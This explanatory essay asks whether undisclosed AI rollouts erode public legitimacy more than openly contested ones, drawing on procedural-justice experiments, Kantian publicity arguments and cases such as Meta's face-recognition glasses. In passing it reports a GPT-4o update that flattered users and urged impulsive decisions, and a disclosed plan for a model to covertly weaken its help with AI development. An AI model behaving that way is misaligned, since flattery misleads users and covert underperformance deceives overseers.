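# Quiet AI Deployment and Public Legitimacy: What Procedural Justice Research Says About Undisclosed and Openly Contested Rollouts

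## What quiet deployment is and what legitimacy means

Quiet deployment means putting an AI capability into use without telling the people it affects beforehand, or telling them in a way that few will notice. Companies that build AI systems and governments that buy them both do this, sometimes because the change looks too small to mention and sometimes because they expect an outcry and want to avoid it. In an openly contested rollout, the deployer instead announces the capability and its reasons for using it in advance, so that opponents can object before it takes effect. Either approach can reduce the deployer's public legitimacy, which is roughly people's acceptance that it had the right to decide. People disagree about which approach reduces legitimacy more, partly because they do not always compare the same things.

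In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then ran on. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update four days after the rollout started. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had not announced the change proactively because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI was trying to avoid opposition. Still, many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and they had no warning that the model was about to change.

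### Who deploys, and what counts as deployment

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

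Deployment is harder to define. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as releasing an AI system, whether as a bare model, an application or a service, and notes that release can be gradual or gated as well as general. SB 53 defines it more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access for developing or evaluating the model. Both definitions focus on release from a company to its customers.

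Much of the use that matters happens before that point. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it already performs tasks and generates value. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for privileged work such as AI research, safety evaluation or generating training data, even when customers can use the same model.

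Quiet deployment has to include use inside the company, or the term would leave out the least visible cases. If deployment meant only release to outsiders, a company could run its strongest model on its own research for months without having deployed anything. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use, but California exempts those summaries from its public records law, so the public might never see them. Outsiders still have a stake in internal use because, as Kwon and Casper argue, a company's internal systems affect how quickly its later products arrive and what they can do.

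### The forms quietness takes

The GPT-4o update is the simplest form of quiet deployment, in which the developer announces nothing. A developer can also hide a function inside a product that it has announced. Meta shipped face-recognition code for its smart glasses inside an app on millions of phones while publicly describing the feature as undecided, according to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*. This case is borderline because Meta had not launched the feature.

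A company can disclose a practice in a way that few people are likely to notice. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the AI company Anthropic used one paragraph of a 319-page system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards) to disclose that Claude Fable 5 would covertly weaken its help with advanced AI development. A company can also launch a product when critics are busy elsewhere. The digital-rights group EFF quotes an internal Meta document, first reported by The New York Times, about launching face recognition while likely critics had "their resources focused on other concerns".

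Quiet deployment also includes uses that never reach customers, both inside AI companies and in government. Anthropic's staff widely used the company's Mythos model during the later stages of its development, according to company disclosures cited by Charnock and colleagues. The US military used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the public learned of it through unnamed sources, such as those in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

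These cases differ in how much an attentive outsider could have known. A buried paragraph and a well-timed launch can both satisfy a literal duty to publish. SB 53, for instance, lets a developer publish its transparency report at the same time it deploys the model, and accepts a system card as that report. Because checking whether a document exists will not reveal this kind of quietness, a better test is whether the people affected could realistically have known in time to object.

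The cases differ in motive too. OpenAI misjudged the size of a change, the Meta document discussed the strength of the opposition, and a military has operations to protect. Motive may affect how the public reacts, though it is not part of the definition of quiet deployment.

### Legitimacy as belief and legitimacy as entitlement

Scholars use "legitimacy" in two senses. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that they should accept its decision. In the sociologist Max Weber's classic account, every system of authority rests on such a belief among those who obey it. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker is entitled to decide, regardless of what anyone believes. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that writers on automated decisions repeatedly conflate the two. They point out that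 someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate means that the police have no right to use it, and is making no claim about what other people believe.

What would give deployers the right to exercise power over people is contested. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible grounds, which are the consent of those affected, justification by reasons the public can share, and democratic authorisation. They expect different kinds of power to need different grounds. They also hold that a new power relation needs new justification, while a power society has already legitimated, such as an employer's power to hire within the law, does not. This matters for deployment because a new capability often gives an existing decision-maker a new power.

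The public can believe for a long time that an institution is legitimate when it is not. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They add that people become reluctant to re-examine an institution once it is part of daily life. If that holds for AI products, a company that deploys quietly benefits from late discovery, because by then users may depend on a product they would have opposed.

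Legitimacy is easy to confuse with trust, popularity and alignment. Trust is an expectation that someone will behave honestly or competently. A patient may trust a doctor's judgement completely and still deny that the doctor may operate without asking. Popularity doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of social media. Platforms greatly widened people's access to speech and audiences, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri also distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right goals safely. A system's good behaviour doesn't establish that whoever set its goals had the authority to do so.

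Legal compliance, the third, is evidence of legitimacy but not the same thing. Under SB 53's timing rule, a developer can fully meet its duty to publish and still leave people no chance to respond. The law still matters to legitimacy, since many people accept a decision because a lawful body made it under known rules.

When people ask whether quiet deployment reduces legitimacy more than an openly contested rollout does, they usually mean perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments can measure. Perceived legitimacy matters in practice because a deployer needs people to keep tolerating what it does. But a finding that secrecy did not reduce it would not show that the deployer had a right to keep the deployment secret.

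### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone makes a decision. It differs from the fairness of the result and from outcome favourability, which is how far the decision matches what a person wanted. The research began with legal trials. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker proposed that the fairness of the process has its own effect on how satisfied people are with the way a dispute is resolved. They separated process control, the opportunity to present evidence, from decision control, power over the final ruling. For a model release, process control would mean that affected people can put evidence and objections to the developer before launch, and decision control would mean that they can block the launch or share in the vote.

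In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), the psychologist Tom Tyler reviewed research that had found process control to matter more than decision control, or even to be the only one of the two that mattered. If that carries over to AI, a developer could keep the final decision and still win acceptance by holding an honest hearing.

In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people might judge a procedure. In the table below, the middle column follows Tyler's definitions, and the last column applies each rule to a release.

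| Leventhal's rule | Meaning | In a decision to release a model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | The developer holds a lucrative model to the threshold that stopped an earlier one |
| Bias suppression | The procedure prevents favouritism and other outside bias | People who profit from the launch do not have the only say |
| Accuracy | The procedure yields solutions of high quality | Testers have enough time and access to find dangerous capabilities |
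| Correctability | Opportunities exist to correct unfair or mistaken decisions | The developer can restrict or withdraw the model, and outsiders can ask it to |
| Representation | Affected parties take part in the process | Users and non-users can raise concerns before launch |
| Ethicality | The process accords with general standards of fairness and morality | The developer does not mislead people about what the model does |

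A developer working in secret can follow several of these rules, for example by testing carefully and applying its thresholds consistently. But it cannot offer representation to people who do not know that a decision is pending, and it can hardly offer them a way to get the decision corrected. Outsiders also cannot check whether it followed the other rules, so even a scrupulous private process gets no credit until somebody describes it.

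Tyler then tested such criteria on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven considerations each contributed separately to their judgements of fairness, including the authorities' honesty and whether they had tried to be fair. What people meant by fairness varied with the situation rather than with the kind of person, so results from a courtroom may not apply to a software launch. People affected by a quiet deployment, unlike people in court, also may not know that anyone has made a decision.

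Tyler later condensed the criteria into four elements in an essay for judges in Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness*. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the authority decides, and it helps only if people feel the authority sincerely considered what they said. In a release decision, it would mean consulting people early enough for their views to affect the release. Neutrality means deciding by rules instead of personal opinion, applying them consistently, and being open about how they apply. For a developer, this would mean publishing its release criteria in advance and showing how the new model met them.

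Respect covers courtesy and regard for people's rights. For a release, that might take only a plain notice where users will see it and a working way to complain. The last element is trust in the authority's motives. People look for signs that an authority is honest about why it acts and is trying to do right by everyone involved. A developer would have to give its real reasons for launching, including the commercial ones.

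Tyler treats openness as part of neutrality, but it deserves separate treatment here because quiet deployment undermines it so directly. Openness can mean transparency in rationale, which is publishing the reasons for a decision that may have been made in private, or transparency in process, which is letting the public watch the decision being made. A developer could publish its reasons without opening the process, and most corporate disclosure, where it exists, does only that.

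### The four situations to compare

"Quiet or contested" sounds like a choice between two things. There are at least four.

If a quiet deployment is never discovered, perceived legitimacy does not change, because people have nothing to react to, and only the question of normative legitimacy remains. If someone other than the deployer reveals it, people can object to both the capability and the concealment, and it may be hard to tell which is driving their anger.

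An open rollout may or may not give the public influence. Without influence, the deployer announces its plans, listens and proceeds unchanged. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the human-rights institute IHRB, describes something like this as a common complaint in communities facing large data-centre projects, where companies consult residents but residents rarely feel heard. With influence, the public's objections can delay, narrow or stop the launch.

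Whether the public sees quiet or openly contested deployment as more legitimate depends on which cases are compared. A quiet deployment that is never discovered will, almost by definition, be seen as more legitimate than one that is openly disputed. But an open process that changed in response to objections looks much safer than a quiet deployment that is exposed. The comparison is harder when the open process changed nothing, because in both cases people feel that someone else had already decided.

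A deployer does not know in advance whether a quiet rollout will be exposed. Let *p* be the chance of exposure, *E* the legitimacy lost if that happens, and *C* the legitimacy lost in an open dispute. The expected loss from a quiet rollout is *p* × *E*, which is smaller than *C* whenever *p* is below *C*/*E*. If exposure does three times the damage of an open dispute, a quiet rollout has the smaller expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. *C* depends on whether the open process gives people influence. *p* depends on what kind of quiet deployment it is. Kwon and Casper note that a public product generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while internal use generates none of these. This calculation leaves out normative legitimacy.

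The same problem distorts the historical record, because undiscovered deployments are missing from it. The known cases are the ones that went wrong for the deployer, so they make quiet deployment look worse for deployers than it is on average. Experiments can correct for this by controlling what people learn and when, though participants have less at stake than people affected by real deployments.

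There are four competing views on how disclosure affects legitimacy. The first is that quiet deployment forfeits legitimacy because it denies people a say in the decision and the reasons for it, which lead people to accept even decisions that go against them. Sceptics answer that people judge mainly by results and will forgive a quiet launch if the capability serves them well. Defenders of confidentiality argue that some deployment decisions should stay secret, provided that the deployer openly states and defends the rule permitting the secrecy, an arrangement known as second-order publicity. Critics of corporate consultation say that disclosure is not enough, because people who can see a decision coming but cannot change it have little reason to regard it as legitimate.

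## The case that quiet deployment forfeits legitimacy

People who think quiet deployment forfeits legitimacy make two independent arguments. The psychological argument is that people accept a decision more readily when the decision-maker has treated them fairly, and a quiet deployer has not dealt with them at all. If this is right, a quiet deployer loses legitimacy only once people find out. The normative argument is that anyone with power over others owes them a justification, so a quiet deployer has done wrong even if nobody ever learns of it.

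### Why people care about procedure

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted to present their evidence mainly because it helped them get a fair result. On that account, voice is useful only while it can still change the decision. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a further reason, the group-value explanation. People care about their standing in the groups they belong to but can rarely observe it directly, so they infer it from how the people in charge treat them, including whether officials listen to them before deciding. Never being asked implies that their views don't count, which can hurt even when the decision turns out well for them.

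The argument is that people judge a procedure fair when it suggests that the authority regards them well, and that this makes them more willing to accept the decision and keep recognising the authority, even when they lose. People who lose after a fair hearing can attribute the loss to an honest weighing of reasons, while those who lose without a hearing have to guess why and may plausibly suspect favouritism. Abiri applies this to AI, arguing that even accurate decisions look arbitrary when people cannot tell why a system made them.

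People who discover a quiet deployment learn that someone made a decision about them without asking. They are likely to infer that the deployer did not value their views. They will probably judge it more harshly if it kept quiet to avoid an argument, because it must have considered their objections and treated those objections as an obstacle.

### Voice before and after a decision

If voice matters only because it can change the result, then asking people for their views after the decision should do nothing for them. If it also shows regard for people, asking late should still help somewhat. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) by giving 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal. Some students could express their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. The students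 then judged how fair the procedure had been.

Students who spoke before the goal was set gave the highest fairness ratings, those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, and those who had no voice gave the lowest. How much control the students felt they had accounted for some of the effect of voice on fairness, but not all of it. They seem to have wanted influence, which would explain why those who spoke early gave higher ratings than those who spoke late. But they also valued being heard when the goal was already fixed, which the wish for influence does not easily explain.

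For a developer, the closest equivalent to late voice is a feedback form that opens after launch. The experiment suggests that such a form would recover some, but not all, of the fairness lost by not asking people first. An apology without a chance to reply gives people even less. It can still help if it honestly explains the deployer's motives, since people also judge authorities by their honesty.

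The experiment probably makes late voice look better than it would after a quiet deployment. The experimenter did not hide the goal from the students, and they could comment without anyone having to expose it first. When a quiet deployment is exposed, the deployer invites comment under pressure, and people may see the invitation as damage control. The group-value explanation predicts this reaction, because a forced invitation is poor evidence that the deployer cares what people think.

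The experiment may also understate the value of late voice, because developers can change software after releasing it. Early feedback on OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, came too late for the launch but in time for the decision to withdraw it. Feedback is much less useful when the harm is irreversible. If a stranger's smart glasses have already identified someone in the street, a software update cannot undo that.

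The students also had little at stake, and they rated the fairness of a procedure, not whether they recognised someone's right to decide. Lind and his colleagues show that voice affects perceived fairness. The claim that perceived fairness leads people to accept an authority depends on studies such as Tyler's Chicago survey, which did not randomly assign people to fair or unfair treatment.

### The publicity principle

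The normative argument begins with Immanuel Kant, who proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives Kant's example of a large state that plans to absorb a smaller neighbour to secure its territory. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took the plan's dependence on secrecy as a sign that it was unjust.

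Kant's test requires only that a rule could survive publication, not that the person acting on it publish anything, so it does not condemn every quiet deployment. OpenAI, for instance, could have told everyone in advance that it would not announce changes it thought subtle, such as the GPT-4o update, and still followed that rule. The rule might be a poor one, and a rule that passes the test may still be unjust for some other reason, but this one does not depend on secrecy. A rule of hiding launches from the people most likely to object would fail the test, because those people would start looking for hidden launches once they knew of it.

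Kant's test requires only that a policy could withstand publicity, so the case for actual disclosure needs a further argument. The philosopher David Luban, who restated the test in 1996, argued that the best way to get officials to adopt policies that could withstand publicity is to make it likely that the policies will have to. John Stuart Mill had made a related point about voting, that people who expect to account for their actions have to work out beforehand what they would say. Similarly, an AI developer that knows it must announce a launch has to prepare reasons that outsiders might accept. The evidence on whether publicity improves people's reasons is mixed, however. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than behind closed doors.

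John Rawls made actual publicity a condition on principles of justice. Citizens should know the principles that govern them and know that others know them too. The principles should be clear enough to follow, and people should be able to check whether others comply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers defend this condition partly by arguing that people cannot freely identify with constraints they don't understand. They also argue that citizens are more likely to support institutions they can see to be just, a claim close to Tyler's psychology.

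*Publicity in morality* (2010), by the philosopher Brad Hooker, defends a similar requirement for moral rules in general against criticism from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. Hooker argues that people cannot justify themselves to one another with a rule that is unsuitable for public acknowledgement. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had given a reason to doubt the requirement in 1874, arguing that an act could be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, because other people would copy it or misunderstand it. He added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. A developer that hides a useful capability for fear that the public would misunderstand it is reasoning in much the same way.

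Luban replied to such reasoning that leaders must first show that they know better than the public, and that we can check this by looking at how they became leaders. Companies mostly choose executives for their ability to build and sell products. That may make them good judges of whether a feature works, but it doesn't give them special insight into how much a passer-by should mind being identified.

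The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Rawls's condition demands too much, because people can act justly in good faith even when nobody can verify it. A husband who says his back hurts too much to do the washing-up, for example, may be telling the truth. Defenders of the condition can answer that good faith is enough when little is at stake, and that people need more assurance as the stakes rise. This seems sensible for AI too, since users can reasonably take a developer's word for a minor improvement but not for a capability that could seriously harm them. Rawls was also writing about the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions, and most product launches fall outside that. Stone and Mittelstadt cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that some technical systems now belong to this structure because they influence major institutions. For other systems, Rawls's condition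 supports the case only by analogy.

Bernard Williams offers the most direct argument against silence. In an essay in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he held that a state must justify its power to each person subject to it, a requirement he called the "basic legitimation demand", and that merely having the power is not a justification. A deployer that says nothing has offered no justification, however good its private reasons were. Williams added that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. If this carries over to AI, a company could not defend a quiet launch by citing its users' later acceptance, at least where they accepted it because they could no longer manage without the product. The analogy is imperfect because dependence on a product is a milder form of pressure than state coercion.

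### "Launch while our critics are busy"

Meta's May 2025 memo about launching face recognition while its critics were busy is an unusually clear test of the publicity principle. SAN's *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses* reports that the memo set out plans by Meta's Reality Labs, which works on smart glasses, to introduce the feature when opposition would be minimal. The Washington Times (2026) adds that Meta had planned to introduce it at a conference for blind attendees.

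Meta could have openly justified the feature by saying that it would tell blind people who is in front of them, and saying so would not have made it less useful. The timing, however, would have lost its advantage if Meta had announced that it would launch while critics were busy, because they could then have rearranged their priorities.

Something like this happened after The New York Times reported on the memo in February 2026. The following month the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and 63 other organisations wrote that, despite Meta's plan, they would oppose the feature "on all fronts". In June WIRED revealed the code in Meta's app, which was on 50 million phones according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta removed the code within days, which *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) attributed to public demands. *Meta's smart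 glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that the feature did not appear to be switched on. The memo is therefore evidence of a plan that Meta never carried out.

Meta's attempt to avoid its opponents also gave them another argument against the company. The Washington Times reported that a coalition of groups called Meta's reasoning "frankly shameful". Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout* quotes an April letter arguing that a company with Meta's record should be earning back trust instead of exploiting a political crisis. These groups opposed the feature anyway, so their letters are weak evidence of how the wider public felt.

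A plan can fail Kant's test and still be just. Announcing the date of a police raid on the mafia would defeat it, yet a secret raid can be just. Luban therefore asks why publicity would defeat a plan. Failure indicates injustice only if the people who would defeat the plan have, at least in part, morally justifiable grounds for doing so. Gangsters who want to avoid arrest have no such grounds. The organisations opposing Meta feared that stalkers, scammers and authoritarian governments would use the glasses to identify people. Someone could think these fears exaggerated and still accept them as legitimate grounds for objecting. Meta's plan therefore fails Luban's narrower version of the test too.

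Meta could also describe its rule more generally, as "a company may choose when to release its products," which anyone could publish. Kant never settled how general a maxim should be, and more general maxims pass more easily. The best reply is that a description should include whatever determined the decision. If the timing depended on the critics being busy, a rule that omits them is not the one Meta planned to follow. But this reply works only when outsiders know the real reason, and here they learned it from a leak.

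A more serious weakness is that Kant's test favours the powerful. Kant accepted that a ruler with irresistible power could publish almost any rule, because nobody could stop it. Similarly, a dominant company might announce that it will launch regardless of public opinion, and then do so. It would pass Kant's test, while a weaker company that needed secrecy would fail. Williams's demand avoids this defect because someone who can ignore every objection still owes people a justification.

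### Whether companies owe what courts and police owe

Much of the evidence on procedural justice comes from courts and police forces, and much of the philosophy is about states. Citizens cannot choose a different police force, but customers can usually stop using a product they dislike, and companies change their products all the time without consulting anyone. Few people would think a bakery needs public authority to change a recipe. The group-value explanation may also be weaker for AI products. Chatbot users may not think of themselves as members of any group that the developer leads, in which case they would not infer anything about their standing from being ignored.

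The experiment by Lind and his colleagues partly answers this objection. Voice affected how fair the students thought the procedure was, even though they were dealing with an experimenter rather than a public authority. But an experimenter can set a participant's goal, while a company normally cannot tell its customers what to do. The psychological evidence therefore applies best to deployments in which a company or its client makes decisions about people.

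Philosophers who apply legitimacy to companies usually start from power, which Stone and Mittelstadt define as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. By that definition, companies that design and deploy automated decision systems have power whenever those systems help decide who gets a job or medical treatment. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, gave the private company Northpointe influence over pretrial detention, which the state had previously controlled. The defendants were not Northpointe's customers and could not switch to another provider. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees that AI creates a new need for legitimacy in such cases, because courts were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new party now has power over the defendant, so the new relationship needs its own justification.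 Their reply seems right for COMPAS, but it has less force when a developer adjusts a chatbot's tone, because the parties and their relationship stay the same.

Consent has to be informed and voluntary, so people cannot consent to a change they don't know about. They also cannot cancel a subscription over it. When a company defends a quiet launch by saying that users can go elsewhere, its own silence has made that choice harder. If the company announces the change openly, users can still leave, even if it ignores every objection.

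Leaving is sometimes impractical even for people who know a system is in use. There may be only one provider, every provider may use similar systems, or the alternatives may be too far away or too expensive. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people with less money have fewer alternatives, so a theory that relies on consent leaves the poorest most exposed to systems they never really agreed to. They conclude that consent can legitimate low-risk systems at best.

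The objection fails most clearly for people who are affected but aren't customers. The Consumer Federation of America and its co-signatories argued that face recognition in Meta's glasses would harm people "regardless of whether they use Meta products", and whether or not they knew about it. Someone identified by a stranger's glasses on a train has no account to close. Such people can still turn to regulators or the courts, but usually only once they know the feature exists. A quiet launch takes away their chance to object before the harm occurs.

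This reply supports a duty to tell people and hear them, but it does not show that a company that does both is entitled to deploy. Stone and Mittelstadt compare the problem to managing a friend's money. Someone might be a far better investor than the friend, and consult the friend carefully, but still have no right to take over the friend's finances. Abiri makes the same point about Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Its reasoned opinions can make Meta's use of its power less arbitrary, but they do not explain why Meta should have that power. If a company never had the authority to deploy, a quiet launch cannot forfeit it. The company instead loses people's belief that it had the authority, along with any chance of winning their permission beforehand.

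Internal deployment is the hardest case for both sides. When a company uses an unreleased model only for its own research, the model has no customers, so the argument that customers can leave does not apply. It is also less clear who is subject to the company's power, because using a model to write code is not a decision about anyone outside the company. The case for disclosure depends on the wider effects of that use. If the model could cause serious harm outside the company, the public has an interest in knowing about it, and people could not protect themselves by refusing to buy it.

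## The case that people judge the result more than the procedure

Sceptics about procedure think people judge a capability mostly by how it affects them, and much less by how it was introduced. They expect the public to accept a useful and safe capability that nobody announced, and to reject a harmful one however openly it was debated. For example, students in England rejected the exam grades an algorithm gave them in 2020, even though the regulator had consulted on its approach beforehand. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because the model flattered people, and it would probably have had to withdraw the update even if it had announced the change.

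If the sceptics are right, quiet deployment is usually the better choice for the deployer. If people react only to the capability, they will react in much the same way whether they learn of it from a press release or a leak, so exposure (*E* in the earlier calculation) damages legitimacy about as much as an open dispute (*C*). A quiet rollout then has the smaller expected loss whenever there is some chance that nobody finds out. This reasoning fails if people object to the concealment itself, because *E* is then larger than *C*.

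### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

A deployer deciding whether to consult people wants to know whether consultation will lead more of them to accept the decision. Researchers had seldom tested this directly. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 had experimentally varied the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley, for instance, had measured only perceived fairness.

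Esaiasson and colleagues then ran 28 experiments of their own. Nineteen were vignette experiments, in which people read about an imaginary decision, usually on a proposal to ban religious symbols in local schools. Participants said whether they supported the ban, and then read that politicians, expert officials or citizens voting in a referendum had decided for or against it. The researchers chose the decision-maker at random, and usually the decision as well. Because they already knew what each participant wanted, they could tell who had won or lost.

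In the other nine experiments, the researchers gave secondary-school classes real money, the equivalent of about $290 per class on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. They randomly assigned each class a procedure for making the decision, such as a direct vote or a decision by elected representatives. In all 28 experiments, participants rated how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

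In the standard theory, the procedure affects how fair people think the process was, which in turn affects whether they accept the decision. Esaiasson and colleagues added two effects of outcome favourability to this model. People who get what they wanted are more willing to accept the decision for that reason alone, and they also tend to think the process was fairer, which raises their acceptance further.

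In the first experiment, getting the preferred result raised acceptance about four times as much as holding a referendum did. The researchers recruited 312 adults among travellers at Gothenburg's central station. Deciding by referendum, instead of leaving the matter to officials, raised perceived fairness by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving from the bottom of that scale to the top raised acceptance by 0.378. The referendum therefore raised acceptance by 0.108 through perceived fairness, but a tiny direct effect in the opposite direction reduced its total effect to 0.097. Getting the preferred result raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which added 0.074 to acceptance, and it also raised acceptance directly by 0.323, for a total effect of 0.397.

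Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's total effect as consistently about twice as strong as the procedure's, but the gap was wider in most of the experiments. The outcome had a statistically significant total effect in all 27 main experiments, while the procedure had one in only seven. The table shows the first experiment and three others that bear on quiet deployment.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Procedure's total effect on acceptance | Outcome's total effect on acceptance |
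|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or expert officials decide on a school ban | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Class may or may not discuss the options before an expert decides | 118 students | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| Class vote stands, or the organisers force a second vote to help the losing option | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum or elected councillors decide on a ban on begging | 1,001 adults | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

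The classes that left the decision to an expert come closest to the public's position when a company decides alone. Students who could discuss the options beforehand thought the process was fairer, as Lind and his colleagues would have predicted, but they were hardly more willing to accept the result. Similarly, if a developer consults the public and then does what it had planned, people might think the process was fairer but oppose the product about as much.

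The forced second vote mattered much more, with an effect on acceptance over half as large as that of winning or losing. This is a problem for the sceptics' case, because a launch timed to avoid opponents, like the one in Meta's memo, resembles a rigged vote more than a missing discussion.

The last row comes from an experiment in which Esaiasson and colleagues tested their finding on a random sample of Swedish adults, using a dispute then prominent in national politics, and the finding held. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports a similar pattern from two survey experiments with the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference.

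None of the 28 experiments hid a decision from the people it affected. Participants knew that someone would decide, and they learned who had decided and how. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a "decent democratic authority" whose procedures are already acceptable has little to gain by improving them. The experiments don't measure how much an authority loses by hiding a decision, and the rigged vote suggests that this loss could be larger than that gain.

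### Why fairness ratings depend on who won

In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got the result they wanted also rated the process as fairer, even though the researchers had assigned the procedure at random. Esaiasson and colleagues explain this by motivated reasoning, people's tendency to reason towards conclusions they already favour. Someone who opposes a congestion tax has much more reason than a supporter to look for faults in how the council adopted it. The opponent's motive may be unselfish, such as concern that the tax would be hard on poor drivers.

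This complicates the survey evidence for procedural justice. Perceived fairness strongly predicted acceptance in all 27 experiments, as Tyler's work would suggest. But an authority can choose its procedures, not how fair people think they are, and some of the unfairness people report is disappointment with the result. When someone says in a survey that an AI company behaved unfairly, they may partly mean that they dislike the product.

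People do not always put the result ahead of the procedure. *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the political scientists David Doherty and Jennifer Wolak, who found that people assess clearly fair or clearly unfair procedures reasonably impartially but rely on their preferences when the fairness is uncertain. A silent but routine software update is probably an uncertain case, so users will tend to judge it by whether they like the new version. A leaked plan to launch while critics are busy is harder to excuse, even for someone who wants the product.

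Open debate may also have the least effect on the strongest objectors. Esaiasson and colleagues cite the psychologist Linda Skitka and others, who argue that procedural fairness matters little to people with a strong moral conviction about the outcome, though Tyler has disputed this. They also cite survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedures did not affect people's reactions to issues that were important to them. An honest public consultation on face-recognition glasses would probably not have won over the organisations that promised to fight the glasses on all fronts, but it might have mattered more to undecided people.

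### Fairer policing, unchanged legitimacy

The Swedish participants were reacting to single decisions, most of them hypothetical. The police are a real authority that people deal with for years. Tyler argued that when the police treat people fairly, people come to see them as legitimate and become more likely to obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that fair treatment, legitimacy and obeying the law are correlated in surveys, but they still see a lack of evidence that each causes the next.

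One reason for doubt is that the causation may run the other way. Trinkner and colleagues (2019) explain in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* that people who already regard the police as legitimate may see the same treatment as fairer. Nagin and Telep's main objection is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, through family, community, culture and history, so a few encounters with polite officers cannot change them much. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* argues that three decades of research offer little evidence that deliberately fairer policing substantially improves cooperation. But in a thesis that uses a randomised Scottish police trial and several other experiments, Posch concludes that the causal evidence supports the central role of procedural justice.

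*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that addresses the question directly. The researchers chose 120 crime hot spots, residential street segments with a lot of crime, in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned half to officers who had taken a five-day course in Tyler's four elements of procedural justice, and the rest to officers who had half a day of training in ordinary hot-spot tactics. The trial lasted nine months in each city.

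The course changed what officers did. Observers who did not know which officers had taken it rode along on 129 shifts and saw the trained officers give people more voice and act more neutrally and respectfully. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. On their streets, recorded crime incidents fell by 14% relative to the other streets, and residents were less likely to say that police harassed people or used too much force.

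Yet Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in how legitimate residents thought the police were, either on their own street or across the city. Residents also did not rate the police as significantly fairer overall. The trained officers provided only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets, so untrained colleagues answering emergency calls may have diluted the effect. In Houston, the pandemic also forced the researchers to replace doorstep interviews with telephone ones, and far fewer people responded.

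This is a problem for the idea that better procedure quickly produces legitimacy. It is just as much a problem for the sceptics, because crime incidents fell and residents saw less misconduct, yet legitimacy did not respond to those better results. The simplest reading is Nagin and Telep's, that people's beliefs about an institution change slowly whatever it does in a few months. If the same is true of AI companies, a developer cannot gain much legitimacy from one well-run consultation and may lose little from one quiet launch. Beliefs about companies the public has known for only a few years may change faster, since people have had less time to form a settled view of them.

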